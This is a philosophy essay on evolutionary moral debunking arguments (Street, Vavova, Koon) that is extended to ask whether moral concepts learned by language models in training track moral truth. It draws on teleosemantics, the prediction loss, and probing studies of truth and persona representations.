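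Street herself objects that it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had led us to independent moral truths. The general principle would be that we should give up beliefs whose accuracy we could explain only as a coincidence. This principle gives the right answer about Rosie, since the envelope could favour any of countless things. But the size of the coincidence can't be what matters. Rosie's hunch about pi has a one in ten chance of being right, so its success would hardly be astonishing, but the hunch is still worthless. Some luck is also harmless. A woman who went to a good school was lucky not to grow up in a family that taught her the earth is flat, but the school's teaching explains why her beliefs about the earth are accurate, and Rosie has no comparable explanation.

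This suggests that what matters is a connection between belief and fact. Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke hold that a belief is undermined when we learn that it has no explanatory connection to the facts it concerns, even if we have no reason to doubt that it is safe and sensitive. Both of Rosie's beliefs fail this test, because neither the envelope nor the digits of pi had anything to do with Merkel's associations.

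A belief and a fact can also be connected by a common cause. If a friend tells you on Monday that he intends to see a film on Friday, his intention explains both your belief that he will go and his going. In another version of Carlsmith's story about Rosie, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table, writes the element it hits into the envelope, and makes Merkel associate the same element with apple pie. If Rosie knows this, her feelings about helium are excellent evidence of what the envelope contains, although the contents had no effect on those feelings.

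Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that a natural argument for the explanatory principle supports modal security instead. The argument might be that we care about explanatory connections because beliefs without them tend to be wrong, and that tendency looks like a lack of safety. But this doesn't account for the version of Rosie's story in which she could not have been wrong. The explanatory principle handles that case better, but it is demanding. It might also undermine mathematical beliefs, since many realists think that numbers, like moral facts, have no effects on anyone.

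### How much a source is worth

All these principles give yes-or-no answers, but sources can be better or worse. Probability theory provides a way of measuring the difference. Suppose you think a claim p is 50 percent likely to be true, and then some process yields the verdict "p". Bayes' theorem gives the probability you should now assign to p, where E is the fact that the process yielded that verdict:

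P(p | E) = P(E | p) × P(p) ÷ [P(E | p) × P(p) + P(E | not-p) × P(not-p)]

If p initially has a 50 percent chance of being true, and the process yields "p" 90 percent of the time whether or not p is true, then the probability of p given that verdict is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45), or still 50 percent, so the verdict is no evidence for p. If the process instead yields "p" 90 percent of the time when p is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, the probability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. With 200 claims, half of them true, this second process would yield 90 true claims and 30 false ones, so three quarters of its verdicts would be correct.

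An argument's debunking strength can be defined by the ratio of P(E | p) to P(E | not-p) for the process it describes. The ratio is 1 in the first example, where the verdict is equally likely whether p is true or false, and 3 in the second. Debunking strength increases as the ratio falls towards 1. A ratio below 1 would make the verdict evidence against p, as it would be if it came from a habitual liar, and would therefore rebut the belief rather than merely undercut it.

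Ed's story has full debunking strength because Merkel was equally likely to think of helium whatever was in the envelope. The witch's story has hardly any. Necessary truths cause less trouble here than they did for safety and sensitivity, because the probabilities measure what we have reason to expect rather than how the world might have been. The billionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent, and a hunch that came from Merkel should not change that figure.

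The strength of a debunking argument doesn't by itself determine how confident we should be in the belief it targets. If a verdict is worthless as evidence, we are left with the confidence we had before considering it, which varies from case to case. If Rosie knows that someone drew the envelope's contents from a hat containing a trillion different standards, her belief about helium is almost certainly false, although Ed's story alone is not evidence against it. Street's stronger conclusion, that our moral beliefs are probably mostly false, rested on a similar assumption.

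A realist may answer that she was already nearly certain that pain is bad, so a verdict that provides no evidence leaves her nearly certain. But if her certainty came from the intuition in dispute, she is using that intuition twice. She has to estimate how likely the claim would seem without it, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

### Evidence of one's own unreliability

Suppose we can't say how likely our moral beliefs are to be true once we set aside our moral intuitions. Whether we should then give up those beliefs depends on who has the burden of proof. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* distinguishes two demands that debunkers often confuse. One is that we give up a belief unless we have good reason to think it true, which she compares to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent. The other is that we give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken.

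Street relies on the first demand when she compares evolution to a careless hypnotist who makes you believe that Hayes was the twentieth American president. You have no reason to think that hypnosis would give you the truth about presidents. Street adds that a good reason must be independent of the beliefs in question, since otherwise we could answer her by repeating that pain is bad. Vavova objects that the first demand, with this condition, would undermine nearly everything. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we have nothing left to show that any of them is reliable. We would also have to set aside evolutionary theory, since it rests on observation. Vavova concludes that debunkers should use only the second demand and give us positive evidence of error.

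Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we judge a subject rather than about the subject itself. He holds that we lose our justification for a belief if the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that the faculty behind the belief is unreliable. This principle doesn't undermine beliefs based on the senses, because we have no independent evidence that the senses are unreliable.

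Koon illustrates the independence condition with the example of Alex, whose colleague tells him she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. Alex later sees geese in a field and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because the geese are there. He may be right about the geese, but he can't use them to show that the drug hasn't affected him. Koon thinks realists make the same mistake when they defend our moral sense by pointing out that survival is good.

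Koon also responds to philosophers such as Roger White, who, he reports, denies that our evolutionary history could ever affect whether our beliefs are justified. Koon imagines aliens who believe that certain regions of their planet are forbidden. They can give no further reason for this belief, but they have built an elaborate ethics around it. Visiting scientists discover that these regions probably once held radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' eggs and sperm, so selection favoured those who stayed away. It is hard to believe that the aliens could rationally ignore this discovery.

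Vavova doubts that anyone can produce positive evidence of error about morality as a whole. To show that selection led us astray, a debunker must show that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones. We think they differ partly because we believe that racism is wrong and suspect that hostility to outsiders was once useful, but this reasoning relies on a moral belief. If debunkers may use such beliefs, so may realists, who will say that selection did fairly well because pain is bad and survival is good. If nobody may use them, debunkers can't rule out that the moral beliefs selection favoured are the true ones.

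Koon replies with the case of Pete, who has a box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields". Pete has never heard of these fields, but the box clicks convincingly. Then he learns that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, although he still doesn't know what the fields are or whether they exist. Koon argues that things made for one purpose are useless for most others, as a heart is useless for arithmetic. A moral sense that evolved to promote cooperation is therefore unlikely to detect independent moral truths.

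This is a good reply to the claim that we can never judge a source unreliable without knowing its subject, but it is less convincing about morality. Koon allows that specific information can override the general rule. For example, tree bark evolved to protect trees, but willow bark contains the compound from which chemists derived aspirin. A realist will say that there is a similar connection between cooperation and morality. Koon answers that our only evidence for this is our moral sense. But someone who did not know that morality concerns how we treat one another would arguably not understand the concept. Vavova is sympathetic to a similar claim about the badness of pain.

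An argument in Koon's later paper avoids this difficulty. If evolution could easily have given us any of many conflicting moralities, most of them must contain a large share of falsehoods, whichever moral claims are true. Evolution would then be like a roulette wheel with a different morality in each pocket. Vavova had already rejected this comparison, arguing that we can't call a process random with respect to a subject if we assume nothing about that subject. Koon seems right that the conflict between the moralities is enough to guarantee many errors. But his argument also requires that our values could easily have been different, and he has already exempted some of the most basic values from that claim.

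Koon thinks the independence condition is the least secure part of his case. The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that we should weigh all our evidence together, including the evidence under suspicion. On that view, our conviction that torture is wrong still counts as evidence after we learn where it came from. Koon points out that evidence of unreliability would still often defeat our beliefs, but a realist could then argue that the most obvious moral truths survive.

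Debunkers can avoid many of these problems by targeting fewer beliefs. Vavova proposes that the more beliefs an argument targets, the less revision it can require, because it leaves us with fewer beliefs for judging whether we are mistaken. (She calls the amount of revision the argument's "strength", which is different from debunking strength as defined above.) In her best example, studies found that people prefer a CV with a stereotypically white name to an identical one with a stereotypically black name. This gives employers good reason to distrust their judgment of candidates, because they already believe that race is irrelevant. They can also use that belief to improve their judgment, for instance by reading CVs without the names. Vavova's later paper *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* turns this into a dilemma for the debunker: either we have no reason to worry about our moral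 beliefs, or we have one and can correct ourselves.

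## The argument restated for concepts learned in training

No philosopher seems to have published Street's argument with training in the place of evolution, so the version below is a reconstruction. Its parts do have sources. Dale and Saad state the influence and off-track premises as claims about natural selection, and one can make both claims about training. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses arguments that start from how a language model was trained, although they concern whether models have minds, not whether their moral concepts are any good. The argument runs as follows:

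1. Training strongly shaped the content of the model's moral concepts.
2. Training favoured those concepts because they lowered a loss or raised a reward, and not because they matched the moral facts.
3. If nothing else connects the concepts with the moral facts, any match between them is luck.
4. Nothing else connects them.
5. Therefore, when the model's concepts sort an act as wrong, this gives no support to the claim that the act is wrong, as moral realists understand that claim.

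A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did. For prediction, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of about 0.7, and 5 percent gives about 3.

The influence premise is much safer here than in Street's argument. A network with random weights has no concept of cruelty, so whatever concept it ends up with came from training. Street's critics could say that culture shaped our values more than natural selection did, but culture reaches a model's weights only through training. There is also some evidence that training produces stable patterns for moral matters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to find a direction in those activations for each of 15 kinds of moral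 dilemma, such as liberty against loyalty. It did this at 16 layers, which gave 240 directions, and 239 of them stayed close to the original when the calculation was repeated on random resamples of the examples. So the patterns are not accidents of the chosen examples, but this doesn't show that the network uses them.

Most of the dispute will be about step 4, which Street's critics would also attack. The people who wrote the training text may have been sensitive to moral facts, and the model could then inherit some of that sensitivity. Links between the truths themselves may also help. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) describes a common hope that true statements are so interlinked that a model can use them to fill gaps and correct errors, and asks whether this extends to normative subjects. Even if it does, a model needs enough sound starting points. Without them,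 Rosie the robot could have made her intuitions about helium perfectly consistent and still learned nothing about the envelope.

"No support" in the conclusion means the model is just as likely to sort the act as wrong whether or not it is wrong. Every act in the group may still be wrong.

### Two options for the realist

A realist who accepts the influence premise can say that training had nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, if a model's concept of wrongness matches actual wrongness, the match is due to luck, like the arrival of Street's boat at its destination.

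Or the realist can say that training favoured certain concepts because they matched the moral facts. Parfit suggested something similar about evolution, but that was a hypothesis about the distant past. There is less room for dispute about training, because engineers wrote down the objective. Neither the loss nor the approval reward has a term for whether anything is morally wrong, so moral facts can affect training only through the people who wrote the text, rated the answers or set the standards.

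The tracking reply is therefore false if it means that training checked the model's concepts against moral facts. An indirect version, on which the facts influenced the people who shaped the training, is more promising than anything available to Parfit, because many of those people were trying to work out what is right. Evolutionary pressures such as predators and drought involve no such effort.

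A realist can also accept the conclusion that a model's concepts are worthless as a guide to moral truth. Street's dilemma is an objection to realism because it threatens our own values, but the restated argument concerns only a model's concepts, and moral realism includes no claim about machines. The argument does threaten the hope, which many realists might have, that an AI could discover moral truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) supposes that if moral values are objective, an AI could discover and adopt them, and infers that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted that. Such discovery requires the connection that step 4 denies.

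### Beliefs, reliance and reference

People who worry about the origins of a model's moral concepts may doubt the model's own beliefs, whether a person should rely on its verdicts, or whether the concept picks out a real property. A debunking argument can succeed against one of these targets and fail against the others.

Debunking in its original sense requires a believer who ought to become less confident on learning where a belief came from. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, approach the question by asking whether models have internal representations and dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* examines some arguments that would rule out belief. One holds that a model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence that it is conscious, because training on text full of such descriptions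 fully explains the reports. Someone might similarly argue that prediction fully explains a model's moral verdicts, so we needn't suppose it believes them. Joyce's argument about moral facts has the same form and the same weakness, since an explanation can omit something without showing that it is absent. If the argument works anyway, the model has no moral beliefs to debunk, but we can still ask whether to rely on what it tells us.

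People can rely on a model without it believing anything. We trust a thermometer because its readings vary with the temperature. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages needs its verdicts to vary with what is wrong. She may have evidence about whether they do that has nothing to do with training, for instance from trying the chatbot on cases where she is confident of the answer. A debunker who also accepts Street's premises will question her confidence about those cases, but that argument is about her rather than the model.

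Whether the concept picks out a real property is a further question, because a concept can refer to something and still sort cases badly. People had a concept of gold long before they could reliably tell gold from pyrite. A concept can also sort cases well without referring to the property in question. Suppose a pattern in the network stands for conduct that most people condemn, and people happen to condemn all and only the acts that are wrong. The pattern would sort acts perfectly, but it would still be a concept of condemnation. So proving that a model's concept is or isn't about wrongness would not settle whether its verdicts are reliable.

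### What it means to debunk a concept

Since a concept is neither true nor false, nobody can debunk it by showing that it is unjustified. Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, describes two common ways around this, both of which attack a claim that comes with using the concept. The first attacks the claim that the concept refers to something. Anyone who explains burning by the presence of phlogiston, for example, assumes that phlogiston exists, but it doesn't, which Queloz calls reference failure. The second applies to concepts that do refer to something but presuppose a falsehood, as a racial slur presupposes that its targets are contemptible because of their race. Queloz thinks Joyce's argument about the Napoleon pill, although it seems to be about a concept, depends on the claim that the concept refers to someone, since a pill could easily give you a concept of someone who never existed.

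Neither description quite fits a trained moral concept. The realist is sure that wrongness exists, so the worry is that the model's concept refers to something else, or that it groups acts by some feature other than their wrongness.

Queloz discusses another kind of debunking that is closer to the case of concepts learned in training. A concept can fail to match the way the world is divided up, and its history can give us reason to suspect this. He imagines children who grow up partly in virtual reality, where objects behave differently, and who find that some concepts they formed there don't suit physical things. A text-only language model forms all its concepts from text. Debunking one of its moral concepts means removing our reason to think that the concept refers to the moral property or sorts cases by it.

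Queloz himself doubts that the purpose of moral concepts is to match the world. On his view, they mainly guide and coordinate what people do, and asking who benefits from them is often more useful than asking whether they match the world. If he is right, a concept that fails the debunker's test may have nothing wrong with it. A constructivist can give this answer, but a realist who holds that moral concepts are about independent facts cannot use it to avoid the test.

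Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, uses a distinction between descriptive semantics, which covers what a word means, and foundational semantics, which covers what makes it have that meaning. A concept's history may be part of what gives it its meaning. The debunker of trained concepts relies on this when arguing from how training produced a pattern to doubts about what the pattern is about.

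### Selection of and selection for

According to the off-track premise, training favoured moral concepts for one thing and not for another. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference between selection *of* and selection *for* in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy. A closed tube holds balls of several sizes and is divided by discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. The smallest balls are all green, so there is selection *of* green balls. But there is selection *for* small size, because size got the balls through the holes, and small balls of any other colour would have got through too.

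Suppose training has left a network with a pattern that groups together the acts that really are wrong. Then there has been selection of a concept that matches the moral facts. To find out whether there was selection for matching them, we need cases in which an answer was rewarded without matching the facts, like small balls that aren't green. When a writer was mistaken about what was wrong, the prediction objective still favoured the writer's word, and when a rater was mistaken, the approval reward still favoured the rater's answer. A debunker can say this without knowing which writers and raters were mistaken, which is an advantage because Vavova's main complaint against debunkers is that they need moral beliefs of their own to show that selection led us astray.

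The distinction also exposes a flaw in the off-track premise. Moral concepts could have been learned both "because they lowered a loss" and "because they matched the moral facts", though the premise makes these sound like rival explanations. Natural selection favours everything it favours because it helps organisms reproduce, and we can still say that it favoured hearts for pumping blood. Lowering the loss is the counterpart of helping an organism reproduce, so the question is which feature of the concept lowered the loss. Artiga made much the same point against Street when he argued that the cricket's neurons are useful because they track predators.

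The premise should therefore be that moral concepts lowered the loss or raised the reward by carrying information about what people write and what they like, not about what is wrong. This claim is stronger but still plausible, given what happens when writers are mistaken. A naturalist can resist it by arguing that if wrongness just is some feature of acts that people respond to when they condemn them, such as the suffering the acts cause, then a concept that carries information about that feature carries information about wrongness. In terms of the toy, this would be like discovering that being green is just being small.

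### Evolution, gradient descent and upbringing

Training also differs from natural selection in ways that affect how much of Street's argument carries over. Natural selection changes how common each variant is in a population. In the simplest case, a variant's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its reproductive success and divided by the population's average. If 10 percent of animals carry a gene that gives them a tenth more offspring than the others, about 10.9 percent will carry it in the next generation. New variants come from mutation, which has no tendency to produce helpful ones.

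Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, involves no population. The training software works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then changes them all at once:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The slope is positive if increasing the weight would make the loss worse, so the formula reduces the weight in that case.

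The argument has the same form whether the process shapes one network or a million animals, because a debunker only needs the process to have favoured some results over others for reasons unconnected with moral truth. If anything, the difference strengthens the influence premise. Natural selection responds to little more than how many descendants an animal leaves, and Street thought that it mostly shaped inherited tendencies which only loosely guide our judgments. Gradient descent responds to errors over single words and adjusts the weights that produced them.

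Something more like natural selection does happen at a larger scale, when developers try out different designs and mixtures of data, drop the models that do badly on tests or with customers, and build on the rest. But a particular network gets its concept of cruelty through a process closer to learning within a lifetime. For example, a child says it is unfair that her brother has the bigger slice, and her father explains that it is his birthday. After many such corrections, she uses "unfair" roughly as adults do.

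If learning is the better comparison, Street's reasons for the off-track premise don't automatically carry over. We don't usually think that being taught the word "unfair" debunks a child's concept of unfairness. We would if her teachers had no idea what was unfair, or if they rewarded her for something else, such as flattering them. The restated argument therefore depends on who taught the model and what they rewarded, and we can't learn either from Street's account of reproduction.

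The comparison with a child is imperfect too. She has been hit, left out and cheated, and she minded these things before she had words for them. A language model trained on text has only other people's descriptions of such events. Whether this matters depends on how we learn about morality. If resentment is evidence that someone has wronged you, the child has evidence that the model lacks. If Street is right, resentment is a product of natural selection, and feeling it gives the child no advantage in learning independent moral truths.

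Training also has designers. Developers can, at least roughly, choose what training favours, look inside the resulting model and run the process again, and nobody could do this with the natural selection that shaped our ancestors. So a developer might try to make a model's concept of wrongness match the moral facts, and there would then be something like selection for that match.

A designer can select only for what she can recognise. A breeder can produce dogs that find truffles because she knows a truffle when she sees one. A developer who retrains a model to correct its concept of cruelty has to compare that concept with her own idea of cruelty or her colleagues'. She can remove plain mistakes this way, such as classifying surgery as cruel because descriptions of it are bloody. But her corrections will bring the concept closer to moral truth only if her own judgments are already close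 to it, and a debunker of human morality denies that we have reason to think they are.

### Whether a model's internal states are about the world

All of this assumes that the patterns inside a network are about something. They are lists of numbers that a program computed from text, and they may be about cruelty, or even about dogs, only in the sense that we interpret them that way. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this problem and argued that models can overcome it.

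The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what an internal state represents depends on what it has the function of carrying information about. The paper sets two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

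Text can supply the causal relation because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because our words connect us, through other speakers, to people who have. Text can connect a language model to things in the same way. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human raters. When raters reward answers for being true, the model's success depends on facts outside the text, and internal states persist because they help the model get those facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on prediction alone. Their best examples are models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game and develop internal states that track the position on the board.

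Their argument works less well for wrongness than for uranium. Raters can often look up facts about uranium, so rewarding truth often means rewarding answers that match the facts. Raters also apply moral standards such as harmlessness, but judging an answer harmless is itself a moral judgment, and the debunker disputes whether such judgments track moral facts. The causal condition is also a problem if moral facts have no effects, because no chain of speakers could then begin with them. By the same standard, human concepts would not be about such facts either, which is the problem of semantic access that non-naturalists already face. A naturalist who thinks that the oppressiveness of slavery helped cause the movement against it can say that this oppressiveness also left traces in what people wrote.

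Training might also produce concepts that don't correspond to ours. In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's representations may be partly or wholly "alien", because the pressures that shaped them were alien too. A pattern that is active for cruel acts might represent the kind of thing that gets an answer marked down, rather than cruelty. It would be hard to tell which from the model's ordinary behaviour.

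Several critics think that training can't supply reference in this way. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, points out that teleosemantics was built for animals like the frog, which goes hungry if the cells that detect flies misfire. Nothing comparable happens to a language model. Human raters do the checking, so the model's connection with the world is borrowed from theirs. He thinks real grounding begins with experience, as when a child who is already acquainted with cats learns the word "cat". This claim, if true, would rule out a model's concept of cats as well as its concept of cruelty, so it gives no particular reason to doubt moral concepts. The point about borrowing is more useful to a debunker. A borrowed connection may be good enough for uranium, since the raters plainly have a connection to it, but it can't connect a model to moral facts unless the raters are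 connected to them.

Machine learning research raises a different doubt. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that further training made models better at sorting moral statements into categories, but argues that they improved only by learning which words occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that such patterns carry information about the world because the world helped to produce them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position, that if a model refers to anything, it must do so through the relations among its representations.

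The critic whose view would most change the debunking argument accepts that models represent things but denies that training determines what they represent. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the functions that matter come from what people design, deploy and use a system to do. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because it contains minerals that form crack-resistant plates. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but forming them was the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. Similarly, part of a network can have the function of carrying certain information if this helps the system do the job people use it for, regardless of what training rewarded.

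Suppose this is right and people use a chatbot to find out what is cruel. A pattern that helps the chatbot tell them could then represent cruelty, even though training favoured the pattern because it helped predict text. The debunker could no longer argue directly from the training objective to the conclusion that the concept is about something else. But a state can have the function of carrying information about cruelty and still carry it badly, just as a smoke alarm that never goes off is still a smoke alarm. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also allows for such errors. They note that prey animals often represent a predator as present when there is none, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed predator. A theory of content can therefore imply that a model's concept is about wrongness without giving us any reason to trust what the model calls wrong.

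## Predicting human text as a selection pressure

Whether a model's concept of wrongness is any guide to what is wrong depends on what training rewarded, starting with the prediction objective.

### The cross-entropy loss

The training software tries to make the average loss over the whole text as low as possible. This average is called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

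N is the number of tokens in the text, and xₜ is the token at position t. The term p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to that token given the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the results for every position. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign keeps the loss from being negative. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, so a token the model gave a 50 percent probability adds 1 bit to the sum, compared with about 0.7 using natural logarithms.

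Suppose the text contains many passages that end with a verdict on eating meat. In 90 percent of them the next word is "permissible", in 10 percent it is "wrong", and nothing earlier in the passage indicates which. If the model gives "permissible" a probability of p and "wrong" the rest, its average loss on these words is

−0.9 log₂ p − 0.1 log₂ (1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.47 bits, when p is 0.9. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.68 bits at p = 0.99. Suppose that eating meat really is wrong, and that a model gives "wrong" a probability of 99 percent. Its average loss is almost 6 bits, so training will push it back towards the majority view.

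If people had written the same words but the moral truth had been different, training would have adjusted the model in the same way. So, given the text, the model's verdict is equally likely whether or not the practice is wrong.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies to every subject. If the Eiffel Tower had been in Lyon but people had written the same words, training would have produced the same network. We can trust models about the tower's location because people would have written something different if it were in Lyon. Whether people would have written something different about eating meat if the moral facts were different depends on whether their moral beliefs track the truth, which is a question about humans rather than the training loss.

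### When a model gains by representing a fact

*Are language models rational?* (2024) asks whether a model's internal states represent the world that produced the text or only serve to predict the text. The states can do both, since representing the world may be the best way to predict what people write about it.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) probes models for representations of both what a character believes and what is true, using stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. In some versions she doesn't notice. A model needs to represent what Noor believes is in the pitcher to predict what she will say as she serves the drink, and what is actually there to predict what the customer will say after tasting it.

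A model therefore gains by representing a fact if the fact affects what people write in ways that their opinions about it don't account for. The almond milk has such effects, because it tastes of almonds whatever anyone believes. But a model can predict what Noor, the customer and the manager will say about whether the colleague's swap was wrong by representing what each of them thinks of it. If moral facts have no effects, representing the wrongness itself as well would not improve the model's predictions. If wrongness instead consists of natural facts such as suffering, a model may gain by representing those facts, since people who suffer act and write differently even when nobody has condemned the cause.

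A model can also gain by representing truth in general. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that falsehoods cluster. A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that detects from the first pair whether a sequence is truthful can predict the second attribute better. With a very large number of possible attributes, this reduces the loss on that attribute by

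H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are truthful and about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Even in the second case, the networks learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. They memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of examples. After about 7,500 batches, they developed a truth direction, a direction in their activations that separates the two.

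In this experiment, the "true" attribute is the one most often paired with the subject in the training data. If Churchill had been French in most of the sequences, the networks would have treated that as true. Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false occurred together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance, but these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the journalist was mistaken.

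### Whether truth directions follow truth or opinion

Large models have truth directions too. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) looked for them without information about which statements were true, relying on the principle that a claim and its negation can't both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can also meet this condition. For example, a consistent bigot's opinions would meet it, because he never affirms and denies the same claim.

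A more recent experiment separates truth from the opinions of a particular period. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had a version of Meta's Llama model play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. (This is Benjamin Sturgeon, not the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon.) They used false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe scored each statement on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Further training on 300 answers in character made the model play the part fluently, but raised the scores of the falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained these claims only 14 percent of the time. The direction separating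 what people of the period believed from what they rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

This is good evidence that the model represents the opinions of Darwin's time separately from whatever the truth direction stands for. But educated people now accept nearly every statement that counted as true in the experiment, so a direction for present-day consensus would have given the same result. The finding also may not generalize. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many probes miss falsehoods from models playing characters with false beliefs, possibly because the probes respond to how likely a statement is or whether the character would agree with it.

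In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on one kind of truth generally works on others, including facts about the world, ethical statements and facts about fiction. Only a text makes it true that Frodo carried the Ring, so a probe that works on both that statement and the boiling point of water may be tracking what the relevant texts say. The ethical statements don't help to decide whether it is, because they count as true if people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical.

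A better test is to change the text while keeping the world the same. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of documents about why people use chatbots, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios. Most users want to help others in one set and to exploit them in another. In the third they mainly want to get ahead honestly, and in the fourth they mainly just want to finish a task. These accounts can't all be right. The researchers trained a separate copy of one model on each set, then applied a truth direction found in the original model using statements about cities and translations. In every copy, the account from its own training documents scored as the most true.

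Real training text contains competing accounts, and prediction may favour the true ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights assigned the correct solution 59 percent of the total probability for that solution and all the possible errors. Matching the frequencies in the text would have produced 50 percent. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent, and it stayed within a percentage point of 50 in networks of up to 3 billion weights. When four fifths of the solutions followed the false rule, the network favoured the false solution in 90 percent of comparisons.

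Krestnikov's result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that prediction filters out moral error. A doctrine such as white supremacy gave its believers the same wrong answers in case after case, so it resembles the consistent false rule much more than scattered mistakes. However, the networks were far smaller than commercial models, and they did somewhat favor the truth over one false rule of a different design.

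Better prediction doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the truth either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026) tested versions of the OLMo3 models saved at different points in training. They gave each version some obvious truths and falsehoods, labelled as such, and then statements whose truth value is surprising, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true will get these wrong. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true while their loss appeared stable, so a model with a low loss could be doing either.

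### Kinds of speaker

A model also predicts better if it can work out who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Suppose that the 10 percent of writers who call eating meat wrong are all vegans, and that earlier sentences in each passage show whether the writer is one of them. A model that uses those sentences can give the correct word a probability close to 1 each time. This cuts its loss from 0.47 bits to almost nothing, whether or not the vegans are right about meat.

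Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that accurate writers share features, such as a formal style, and that models distinguish truth from falsehood by learning to represent these writers as a group. The researchers trained a model called Alpaca on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On other questions, which shared no facts with the first set, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. The training can't have taught Alpaca the facts it needed for the new questions, so it probably changed which kind of speaker the model imitated.

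They also trained small networks on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, and some agents nearly always used the correct one. A network could predict that a reliable agent would be right about an operator that agent had never used in training, but only if the training data contained a group of agents who were reliable about every operator. Probes could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from the activations with at least 79 percent accuracy, whichever agent was writing. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the agent.

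Joshi and colleagues do not claim that models have learned what truth is, since the features that accurate writers share may be superficial. They define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. Moral writers also form groups, such as utilitarians and Catholic natural lawyers, and each group is fairly consistent across topics. Grouping writers helps a model predict them, but it doesn't show which group is right.

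### What prediction favours in the moral case

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether a model's internal pattern for moral acceptability depends on the speaker. They trained three kinds of classifier on the activations of a small Llama model, using uncontroversial pairs of actions such as lying to a supervisor about being sick and truthfully reporting an illness. The classifiers were about 99 percent accurate on new pairs, and remained highly accurate when the researchers instructed the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

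They then applied the same classifiers to 300 actions on which Americans disagree, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership. For the actions that conservatives tend to defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent, depending on the classifier, when the model responded as a liberal, and 67 to 97 percent when it responded as a conservative.

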